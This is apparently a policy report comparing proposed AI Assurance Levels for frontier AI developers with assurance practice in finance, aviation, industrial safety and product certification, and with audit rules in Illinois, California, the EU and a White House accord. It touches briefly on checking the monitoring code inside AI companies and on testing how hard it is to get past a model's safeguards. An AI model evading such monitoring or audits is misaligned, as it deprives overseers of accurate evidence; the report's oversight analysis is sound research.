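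The EU dropped the planned move to reasonable assurance. The Commission proposed this as part of a package to simplify the rules, according to *Omnibus package* by the CSSF, Luxembourg's financial regulator. The final directive was adopted on 24 February 2026, according to Harneys' *Streamlining corporate sustainability* (2026). It keeps assurance at the limited level, according to *Omnibus I Directive published* by the law firm Arthur Cox. The directive's preamble gives the cost to companies as the reason for the change.

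Even limited assurance still lacks a common standard. The largest companies began reporting in 2025, on data for 2024, but the new deadline for the standard is 1 July 2027 (Accountancy Europe, 2026). Until then, auditors can use guidelines that European audit regulators issued in 2024. The law also now covers fewer companies, those with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover.

This gives some support to the case for AAL-1. The requirement for outside assurance survived a strong push to cut regulation, and it might not exist if the EU had insisted on reasonable assurance from the start. But the EU dropped the planned move to reasonable assurance after objections about cost, even though the law set a date for it, and years before anyone could see whether it worked. A recommendation that developers move to AAL-2 is easier to drop than a legal deadline.

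Temporary arrangements have lasted a long time in financial auditing too. AS 1000 replaced interim standards that had been in place since 2003, according to the PCAOB release that adopted it, *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024).

### Enron and Wirecard

American audit rules quickly became stricter after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting (about $27 million) than for the audit ($25 million). According to Brundage and colleagues, this weakened the audit because Andersen was in a position to audit work it had helped design, and because its internal incentives favoured keeping the client satisfied.

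Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB and restricted the consulting that auditors may do for companies they audit. This reduced some conflicts between consulting and auditing, but auditors still depended on their clients for fees.

Andersen was supposed to provide reasonable assurance, the higher grade. Investors knew from the grade how much work an auditor was supposed to do, but the grade did not make the auditor willing to report bad news. An AAL-2 audit would have the same weakness if the auditor also sold consulting to the developer. Accenture's two roles at Anthropic raise a similar concern.

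Brundage and colleagues also cite Wirecard, a German payments company, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of cash in its accounts probably did not exist.

The missing cash also shows why auditors seek evidence from outside the company. They can ask a bank to confirm a balance, though this works only if the reply really comes from the bank. In an AI audit, a cloud provider may be able to confirm how many hours a developer's rented chips ran, but usually no outside party can confirm which tests the developer ran or what it left out of a system card.

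### What people think an audit promises

Auditors promise only reasonable assurance, but many people believe that a clean audit means there is no fraud. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap. *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the SEC, the American securities regulator, cites fraud examiners' estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, or about $4.7 trillion worldwide. Much of that fraud will be too small to be material to any one company's accounts, so an auditor could miss it and still have done the job properly.

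Auditors themselves have warned about the gap. When the PCAOB proposed AS 1000, the accounting firm Grant Thornton objected that the new wording could make the gap worse. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the American profession, told the board in a letter that parts of the proposal would confuse investors about the level of assurance an audit provides (CAQ, 2023). Both have an interest in keeping auditors' responsibilities narrow, because auditors could face more blame if investors expected more of them. By contrast, the SEC statement stresses that looking for material fraud is already part of an auditor's job.

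Some audits also fall short of what auditors promise. Brundage and colleagues cite a PCAOB report that found deficiencies in 40% of audits in 2022. That figure covers only the audits the board inspected, many of which it chose because they looked risky. A deficiency here means the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion, though the accounts may still have been right.

The gap could be wider for AI, because AAL-1 is called an audit but provides less than reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues conclude from finance that auditors should either explicitly exclude deliberate deception from an audit's scope or get unusually deep access to look for it.

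A different name for AAL-1 would also help. Accountants call a limited assurance engagement a "review", and METR used the same word in the titles of its reports on Anthropic.

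## How aviation and other safety-critical industries set assurance levels

Engineers used assurance levels for decades before anyone proposed them for AI developers, but the term means different things in different industries. In aviation software, the level depends on how much harm a failure would cause. In industrial safety, it sets how reliably a protective system must work. In computer security, it describes how closely an evaluator examined the product, which is roughly what an AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes.

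### Aviation software: the level follows from the harm

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, requires much more work on an airliner's flight controls than on its reading lights, because a fault in the flight controls can destroy the aircraft. Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes five categories of failure, from catastrophic, which could kill many people and destroy the aircraft, to no effect on safety. Each category has its own level, from A to E.

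The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, such as ensuring that the code meets the detailed requirements. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Every statement and decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
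| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Other published counts of the independent checks are slightly lower. A check is independent if the person doing it did not produce the work, so the checker can be a colleague on the same project.

Suppose an alarm should sound if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. Level C requires tests that run every line of code, so one test in which the alarm sounds would be enough. Level B also requires a test in which it stays silent. At Level A, the developer must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the alarm sounds, which takes three tests: low with the wheels up, low with the wheels down, and high with the wheels up.

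Aviation engineers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. Testing can't practically demonstrate this rate, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure, and a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would need a century to accumulate them. DO-178C therefore specifies how developers should work, and a Level A rating reflects extensive checking of the software rather than a measured failure rate.

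The developer does most of this checking, but in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to certify the aircraft. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to meet the rules but allows others. The applicant submits certain documents and must provide any other evidence on request. The FAA can also choose not to take part in routine liaison with the developer. A Level A project could therefore involve less testing by outsiders than an AAL-1 audit, but a regulator still decides on certification, and the developer has kept evidence for every objective.

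Aviation also has settled rules for changes to approved software. The manufacturer must analyse what a change could affect and repeat the relevant checks. Live certification of an AI system would need a similar rule, but the effects of a change are much harder to trace through a retrained model than through conventional code.

The scale has changed over time. The first version of the standard sorted software into critical, essential and non-essential, and the next used numbers. The FAA publishes a conversion chart so that manufacturers know when they can reuse older software. If the AALs change as auditors gain experience, old audit reports will need a similar chart.

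### Industrial safety: higher stakes, a more distant assessor

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as a system that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. At SIL 1, a system that acts only in an emergency may fail at most one time in ten, and the limit is ten times stricter at each higher level.

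Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* shows how engineers choose a level, using the example of a tank whose pressure would exceed its design limit once every five years without protection. The company will tolerate this once in 10,000 years, so the protection must reduce the frequency by a factor of 2,000. This means it can fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies, which requires SIL 3. The company could instead combine a SIL 2 system that fails one time in 100 with a separate device that fails one time in 20. This works only if a fault in one does not affect the other.

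The level also determines who may assess the system. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted the standard's rules for American mines. Their recommendations stop at SIL 3:

- At SIL 1, the assessor should be a person who did not work on the phase under review.
- At SIL 2, the assessor can be such a person or a separate department.
- At SIL 3, one independent person is no longer enough, and the work should go to a separate department or a third party.

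The full standard requires an independent organisation to carry out the assessment at SIL 4. Intertek (2026), which sells this kind of assessment, offers to act as the independent organisation for SIL 3 and above.

Sammarco and Fries list reasons besides the stakes to choose a more independent assessor, including a complex or novel design, no standardised design, and no service history. Nearly all of these apply to a new frontier model. By this reasoning, the first outside reviews of frontier AI should have strict independence rules, but AAL-1 has the lightest rules on its scale.

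However, according to text from the standard reproduced by Omron, a company's own staff can count as an independent organisation if they are skilled in such assessments and have separate management and resources from the people developing the system. An internal team at an AI developer might therefore qualify, but Brundage and colleagues would not accept that team alone as a source of credible assurance.

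#### A visit of one or two days

In a functional safety assessment, an independent assessor judges whether the protective system will reduce the risk as intended. The assessment must take place before the equipment can endanger anyone. The assessor then recommends accepting the system, accepting it with conditions, or rejecting it, according to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019).

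Functional safety uses the word "audit" more narrowly than AI auditing does. In functional safety, an audit only checks whether people follow suitable procedures, while an assessment is a wider judgment about safety. A plant needs both, and a frontier AI audit, as the term is used in 2026, combines them.

Lundteigen says one or two people typically spend a few days preparing for an assessment and one or two days on the visit and interviews. This is far shorter than the few weeks an AAL-1 audit takes. The assessors read only selected documents, such as the hazard study and the specification. They can work quickly because the standard tells the project team what evidence to keep, and they may also have assessed the design at an earlier stage.

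A short outside review can be useful when the company has already done structured work for the reviewer to check. An AAL-1 team has to spend part of its few weeks deciding what to test and what would count as a pass, so three weeks of AI testing may establish less than a two-day review at a chemical plant.

Even in this field, assessors can miss safety issues that nobody wrote down. The 61508 Association says that the most serious failures to comply tend to be in areas the project team never addressed, and that specification errors caused almost half of serious hazardous incidents. If the specification is wrong, a system can pass every test against it and still be unsafe.

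#### Learning from equipment in use

Plant operators keep checking the original estimates against real failures. Suppose engineers expect a valve to develop two hidden faults per million hours and test it once a year. A fault would go unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that the valve is broken when needed is about 0.9%, which meets SIL 2. If maintenance records then show four faults per million hours, the chance rises to about 1.8% and the valve meets only SIL 1. Testing it every six months would bring it back to SIL 2. Lundteigen notes that more frequent testing compensates for unreliable equipment but does not make it more reliable.

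### Common Criteria: the closest relative of the AALs

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which describes the product's security functions and the conditions in which they should work. A licensed laboratory, usually paid by the vendor, checks the product against this document. A certification body, often part of a government, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

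The evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from EAL1 to EAL7. A contents list published by DIN, Germany's standards body, names EAL1 "functionally tested", EAL4 "methodically designed, tested and reviewed" and EAL7 "formally verified design and tested". At EAL1, the evaluator can work without the developer's help. At EAL2, the developer provides design information and test results, and at EAL4 the evaluator also examines a sample of the source code. EAL7 requires mathematical proofs about parts of the design.

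A higher EAL, like a higher AAL, means a closer examination, not a safer product. The main difference in scope is that an EAL describes the evaluation of a particular product, while at higher AALs auditors examine a whole company and try to rule out deception.

Common Criteria (2022) is also more exact, because it defines each EAL as a predefined package of requirements. Two laboratories working at EAL4 therefore have the same list to complete, whereas AAL-1 only describes typical access, duration and tests.

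Evaluators also rate how capable an attacker would have to be to break the product. They consider the attacker's time, skill, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it. At higher levels, the product must withstand more capable attackers. AI auditors could borrow this method. Reporting that "two experts with ordinary accounts needed 40 hours to get past the safeguards" would be more informative than reporting that the safeguards were strong.

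#### Windows 2000

Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, although users continued to need frequent security patches. The certificate may still have been correct, because it relied on requirements written for well-managed organisations whose users were not hostile and might at most make casual attempts to get around security. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out at the time that few computers connected to the internet fit this description.

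A buyer who saw only "EAL4" would have missed this. An AAL-2 audit of a chatbot could mislead a buyer in the same way if it assumed the company's monitoring was on and the buyer ran a version without it.

The American certification scheme later moved away from general EALs. Most products must now meet detailed requirements written for their type, such as firewalls or mobile phones, with specified tests. This makes results easier to compare because laboratories test similar products in similar ways. The standard's 2026 edition still includes the EALs, according to the contents listed by iTeh Standards (2026).

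The history suggests that the AALs will need test requirements for particular risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A level indicates how thorough an audit was, but two auditors working at the same level could still look for different things.

Common Criteria also has a useful way to describe uneven evaluations. A product with an "EAL4+" certificate met every EAL4 requirement and at least one stricter one, which is listed on the certificate. If the pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran inside OpenAI met all the requirements of AAL-1, a label such as "AAL-1 plus inspection of the monitoring code" would describe it better than AAL-1 or AAL-2.

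### The four scales compared

| Scale | What the level measures | Who sets it | Who checks | Does sale or operation depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, A to E | How bad a failure would be, which fixes the developer's work | The applicant's safety assessment, which the regulator must accept | Mostly the developer's staff; the regulator or its delegates | Yes, unless the applicant uses another accepted method |
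| IEC 61508, SIL 1 to 4 | How reliably a safety function must work | The plant's owner or designers, from a hazard analysis | A person, department or organisation, more independent at higher levels | Often, through safety law or contracts |
| Common Criteria, EAL1 to EAL7 | How deeply an evaluator examined the product | The vendor, or a buyer's rules | A licensed laboratory and a certification body | Only if a buyer or regulator requires it |
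| AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4 | How confident an auditor can be about a developer | The company and auditor, unless someone else requires a level | An outside auditor | No, the scale is voluntary |

AAL-4 describes only the audit. It doesn't mean that a developer's systems are the most dangerous, as an aviation engineer might assume, or that they have the most reliable safeguards, as a plant engineer might assume.

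The table also shows a step that the AALs do not specify. In aviation and industrial safety, engineers first decide how serious a failure could be, and that determines the required work. Brundage and colleagues say the choice of AAL should depend on the stakes, but they do not provide a severity scale or name someone to apply it. A regulator could add a scale, for example by requiring AAL-2 for any model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon and accepting AAL-1 for less dangerous models.

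Such a rule would give developers that rate their own models a new incentive to choose a lower category to save money. Aviation has the same problem.

### Products that makers approve themselves

Under the EU's CE marking system, the maker of an ordinary wheelchair can usually declare on its own that the product meets the rules, but the maker of a pacemaker needs an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has designated to assess riskier products.

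The level of outside scrutiny can depend on whether suitable standards exist, as well as on how dangerous a product is. Under the EU's 2009 directive on toy safety, a maker can rely on its own checks if it has followed European standards that cover all the toy's relevant hazards. If no such standard exists, or the maker has not followed it in full, a notified body must examine a sample.

If the EU treated frontier models like toys, their developers could not yet rely on self-declaration, because no agreed standards cover all the hazards. This supports outside review at an early stage, but it does not show that an AAL-1 review would be enough. A notified body applies legal requirements and can keep a product off the market by refusing a certificate.

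Notified bodies can also be deceived. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, inspected the company's quality system over many years without discovering the fraud. It announced its visits in advance, and staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. French health inspectors uncovered the scheme in 2010.

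In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the old law required notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. New rules adopted that year require unannounced visits to manufacturers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years, with tests on samples.

TÜV Rheinland had a formal mandate and repeated access, but the company it audited could prepare for its visits. An AAL-2 audit would have the same weakness if the auditor and developer agreed on visits and samples in advance.

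### When manufacturers' staff certify aircraft

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers inspect designs and approve them on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the agency has too few engineers to do all the work. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do the delegated work itself.

Over time, the FAA delegated more to manufacturers. It used to appoint individual engineers at these companies, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. A 2005 rule allowed a company to run a unit for this work and choose its members. Boeing's unit began operating under the new system in 2009. Its employees acted for the FAA when they reviewed a design, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

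Boeing started developing the 737 MAX in 2011, under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. The transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. Some increase was normal, because the FAA expected to delegate more work as it became familiar with the design.

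#### A wrong assumption about pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically by moving part of the tail. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor, even though the aircraft had two.

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic. In setting that rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react correctly within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with the other alarms that a faulty sensor could set off.

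US rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS as catastrophic, it could not have let the system rely on one sensor. Applying DO-178C, the software standard, did not correct the mistake, because MCAS worked as its designers had specified, and developers can carefully write and test software for a dangerous function.

The House transportation committee investigated the case and published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. It reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency.

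Boeing later increased the amount MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not, according to the inspector general. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

#### The survey and the crashes

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who did certification work for the FAA. The House committee reported that 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not show that pressure had changed any particular decision. But it was a warning from people the FAA relied on, and it came before the agency certified the MAX in March 2017.

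A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA also failed. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency told airlines how pilots should respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

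For frontier AI, the Boeing case is strong evidence against relying on staff whose employer wants the product approved, but weaker evidence for a short outside review. A reviewer who spent three weeks at Boeing and accepted signed statements would probably have received the same assumption about pilots that Boeing gave the FAA. To learn of the simulator result, which was the most useful evidence, a reviewer would have needed access to the test records or an employee who felt safe mentioning it.

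#### Reform without ending delegation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and to provide specialists to advise them. It forbids managers to interfere with these employees' work and allows fines for doing so. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates certain important tasks.

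The law kept delegation because the FAA still needed the manufacturers' engineers, but it gave the agency more control over them. In February 2024 an expert panel created under the law found that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate.

The FAA can also change how much certification work it delegates to a company. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it returned part of that work after reviewing the company's production quality. AI developers have no comparable permission that an auditor or regulator can withdraw or restore based on the developer's record.

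### What research can supply and what governments must decide

Some differences between frontier AI and these industries will shrink only as the science improves. Sammarco and Fries recommend assessing a particular model of mining machine at a particular mine, so the assessor knows who will use it and what could go wrong. A general-purpose AI model may help a nurse, a novelist and a hacker, so an assessor cannot keep a complete list of its uses.

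AI also lacks comparably reliable failure data. Past faults in a mechanical part such as a valve are a fair guide to future ones because the part does not adapt to get around its safety system. Attackers keep looking for new ways around an AI model's safeguards, and a method that works can spread to thousands of users within hours. Auditors therefore cannot infer a failure rate of one in 1,000 from a filter that stopped 99.9% of last year's attacks. Better incident records would still help with accidental failures, and governments could require developers to keep them.

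Existing test methods also fit AI badly. Lundteigen says that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions, and gives four reasons:

- A developer specifies an AI system largely through its training data, so there is no complete specification to test against.
- Reviewers cannot read through a trained model for design faults as they can with ordinary code.
- The system is too complex to understand fully.
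- It may behave unexpectedly, particularly if the training data was incomplete.

A 2024 technical report suggests ways to use AI in safety functions, and standards bodies are developing it into a formal standard. Until such methods mature, no law can make an auditor's finding about a frontier model as precise as a safety integrity level (SIL).

Other differences are policy choices. US regulators began certifying aircraft designs in 1927, more than 50 years before the first version of DO-178, so they required approval long before mature software standards existed. Brundage and colleagues note that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products and food supply chains do. Immature science would make such scrutiny less precise, but it doesn't explain why a company can release a frontier model without it.

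There is a reasonable argument for delaying mandatory approval. Without agreed tests, a regulator may block safe models or pass dangerous ones, and an official approval could create more false confidence than a voluntary review. Qualified auditors are also scarce, as they are in aviation. These are stronger reasons to limit what an approval claims and which companies need one than to leave the decision to the developer, which faces the same scientific uncertainty and also earns money from the release.

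Governments can also influence assurance as customers, and selling to them has long been an important reason for vendors to pay for Common Criteria certificates. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require frontier AI audits when they buy AI systems, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence. A developer could still sell an unaudited model to everyone else, but would have a reason to pay for an audit before a general law requires one.

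Legal liability for misleading an auditor is also a policy choice. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements. The charge concerned what two of its pilots had told the agency about MCAS. An AAL-1 auditor also depends on what employees say, but a false statement to a private auditor may have only contractual consequences. Lawmakers could make it an offence to knowingly mislead a frontier AI auditor even before better tests exist.

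## What laws and agreements ask for beyond self-assessment

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. Other frontier AI laws mostly require developers to assess their own risks and report their findings to the public or a regulator. None of the main laws, codes or accords mentions the AI Assurance Levels or specifies how confident an assessor must be.

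### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act's audit rule applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the computing power a model uses to answer.

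Each of these companies must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. Every year, it must also hire a third party to check its compliance with these duties. The Act sets several conditions:

- The auditor must have shown competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
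- The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.
- The report must assess the company's internal controls, explain any material failure to comply, and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

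The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI has no such standards of its own yet, so an auditor could borrow accountants' rules on evidence but would still have to decide what to test.

The Act doesn't specify limited or reasonable assurance either. But the report must state whether the company has substantially complied, which is the kind of positive conclusion accountants give after a full audit. An auditor who had only read the company's documents would find that conclusion hard to defend.

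#### What the auditor would check

The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The imaginary company's claim that its model "cannot reliably help with novel cyberattacks" is mostly about helping human hackers, so the auditor might have no duty to examine it.

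Suppose the company covers such help in its framework anyway, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 80 of 100 hacking tasks. Its latest model completes 60. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the tests, that 60 was the real score, and that managers saw it before the release. But the auditor doesn't have to decide whether 80 was a sensible threshold, because the Act requires companies to define their own, and a company that chose 95 would find it easier to comply.

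The legal minimum seems closest to AAL-1. It goes beyond that level in having the auditor look at controls across the company and in giving access to unredacted documents, which is part of AAL-2. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, rerun the company's evaluations or interview staff. An auditor could use the access clause to ask for all of this and reach AAL-2, but could also just check the paperwork.

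The company chooses and pays its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. It could also release several major models between yearly audits.

#### Who sees the report, and what happens if someone lies

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the company redact that version too. The Act doesn't clearly give officials the right to demand an unredacted report, though its drafters seem to have expected officials to hold some, because another clause keeps any unredacted reports that officials hold out of public records.

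The company must describe its redactions and give reasons for them. The Act doesn't require the auditor to confirm that the redactions are fair, although METR did so in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

The Act makes it riskier to mislead an auditor. It prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about their compliance with their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it appears to cover a false answer in an audit interview. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

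The same penalty limits apply to a company that skips its audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so the penalty for a first offence might be less than the cost of a thorough audit.

The Act protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. This protection does not extend to reports made to an outside auditor. Other whistleblower laws may still apply, but an employee who remembers the dismissals at OpenAI could reasonably hesitate before volunteering a problem to an auditor.

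### Where self-assessment is still the legal default

California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law's threshold for reporting incidents as high. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, and they write those assessments themselves.

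New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach. Neither it nor SB 53 requires an annual outside audit, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley groups the two laws with parts of the European Union's AI Act because all of them generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

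These laws can punish a company that hides a result, but they do less about a poor test. If the imaginary company gives its model one attempt at each hacking task and honestly reports the low score, the public learns the score, but the laws don't require anyone to test the model with ten attempts per task.

Even in Illinois, frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't need an audit. They must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, but don't have to summarise their risk assessments.

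### California's verifiers, whom nobody has to hire

In September 2026 California passed two laws about outside assessors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in AI risk. The agency can suspend or end that recognition. Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors, according to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

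A developer may pay its verifier at market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The verifier must be independent of the developer's management and operations. Every year it must report to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. Working groups will help the agency identify standards, and their members must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the systems, but their employers will benefit if the standards are easy to meet.

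AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out certain audits in California without registering, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must turn down work if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This wording is broader than Illinois's ban on financial interests, so it would raise a clearer question about the independence of a firm like Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic and also promotes its products.

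The Legislature softened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the developers they audit. An earlier version would have banned this for 12 months after the audit, but the digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward could comply and still have a reason to be lenient.

Governor Gavin Newsom has since brought the dates forward, so the agency must now publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Until it does, the two laws don't call for any AAL. They regulate who may act as a verifier and let the developer decide whether to use one.

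### What California's experts recommended

Newsom's September order also asked for advice on stricter rules, including whether frontier developers should have to host a state-recognised verifier on site, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports. Another question was whether an outside verifier should check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies already have to file.

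Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which carries his announcement, the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Neither the announcement nor CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* mentions a recommendation on embedded evaluators. But testing a model during training would be difficult without some access inside the company, so the proposal may still lead to embedded evaluators.

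The experts want the state to write its own audit standards with reference to national and international ones. They also propose licensing auditors, and the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or lacked expertise. The published accounts of the proposal don't specify a required level of confidence, so it could lead to audits at AAL-1 or any higher level.

The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies to keep them independent. Companies would apparently still pay for the audits, because the panel wants to add a surcharge to their audit fees to fund a public computing service. If the surcharge is a percentage of the fee, a thorough audit would carry a larger surcharge than a quick one, which would give companies a reason to prefer quick audits.

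These are proposals, and lawmakers couldn't introduce new bills before 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models. He doesn't mention audits in the statement CalMatters quotes.

### Europe's code and its two exceptions

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for more outside testing than SB 53 does. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks, in addition to running their own tests.

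A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer, for the risk in question. It can also do so if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call, and couldn't appoint any. In that case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception relies on the company's own comparison of the two models. If that comparison is wrong, the model also goes without the outside test that might have exposed the mistake. The second exception is a practical response to the shortage of evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help end the shortage.

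Where neither exception applies, the Code asks for something close to AAL-1, because its outside evaluators mainly test models.

### The White House accord and the promise of embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

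The accord has four layers. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and put a board committee in charge of the results. The internal team's role is close to the internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues recommend.

The outside assessor must determine whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The company decides what each control is intended to do, so a filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests passes if it stops half. The assessor reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish anything.

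The accord also does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, though the companies will meet to develop standards. A company could satisfy the accord with an AAL-2 audit or with a few days of testing that fell short of AAL-1.

A voluntary accord probably wouldn't excuse anyone from the Illinois audit. Illinois can accept a federal rule in place of its own Act only if that rule requires outside audits at least as strict as the Act's, and a voluntary accord doesn't require any.

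Anthropic made a more specific commitment that month, to host outside evaluators with access similar to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. This access could give evaluators the evidence required for AAL-2. But the companies choose the evaluators, either company could end the arrangement, and Anthropic plans to keep a right to redact.

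The best-documented embedded assessment is still METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, which ended a month before the promises were made. Since then, Anthropic has named Accenture as an evaluator, and OpenAI was still finalising contracts in October.

### The same questions for each instrument

The levels in the last column are inferences from the criteria of Brundage and colleagues.

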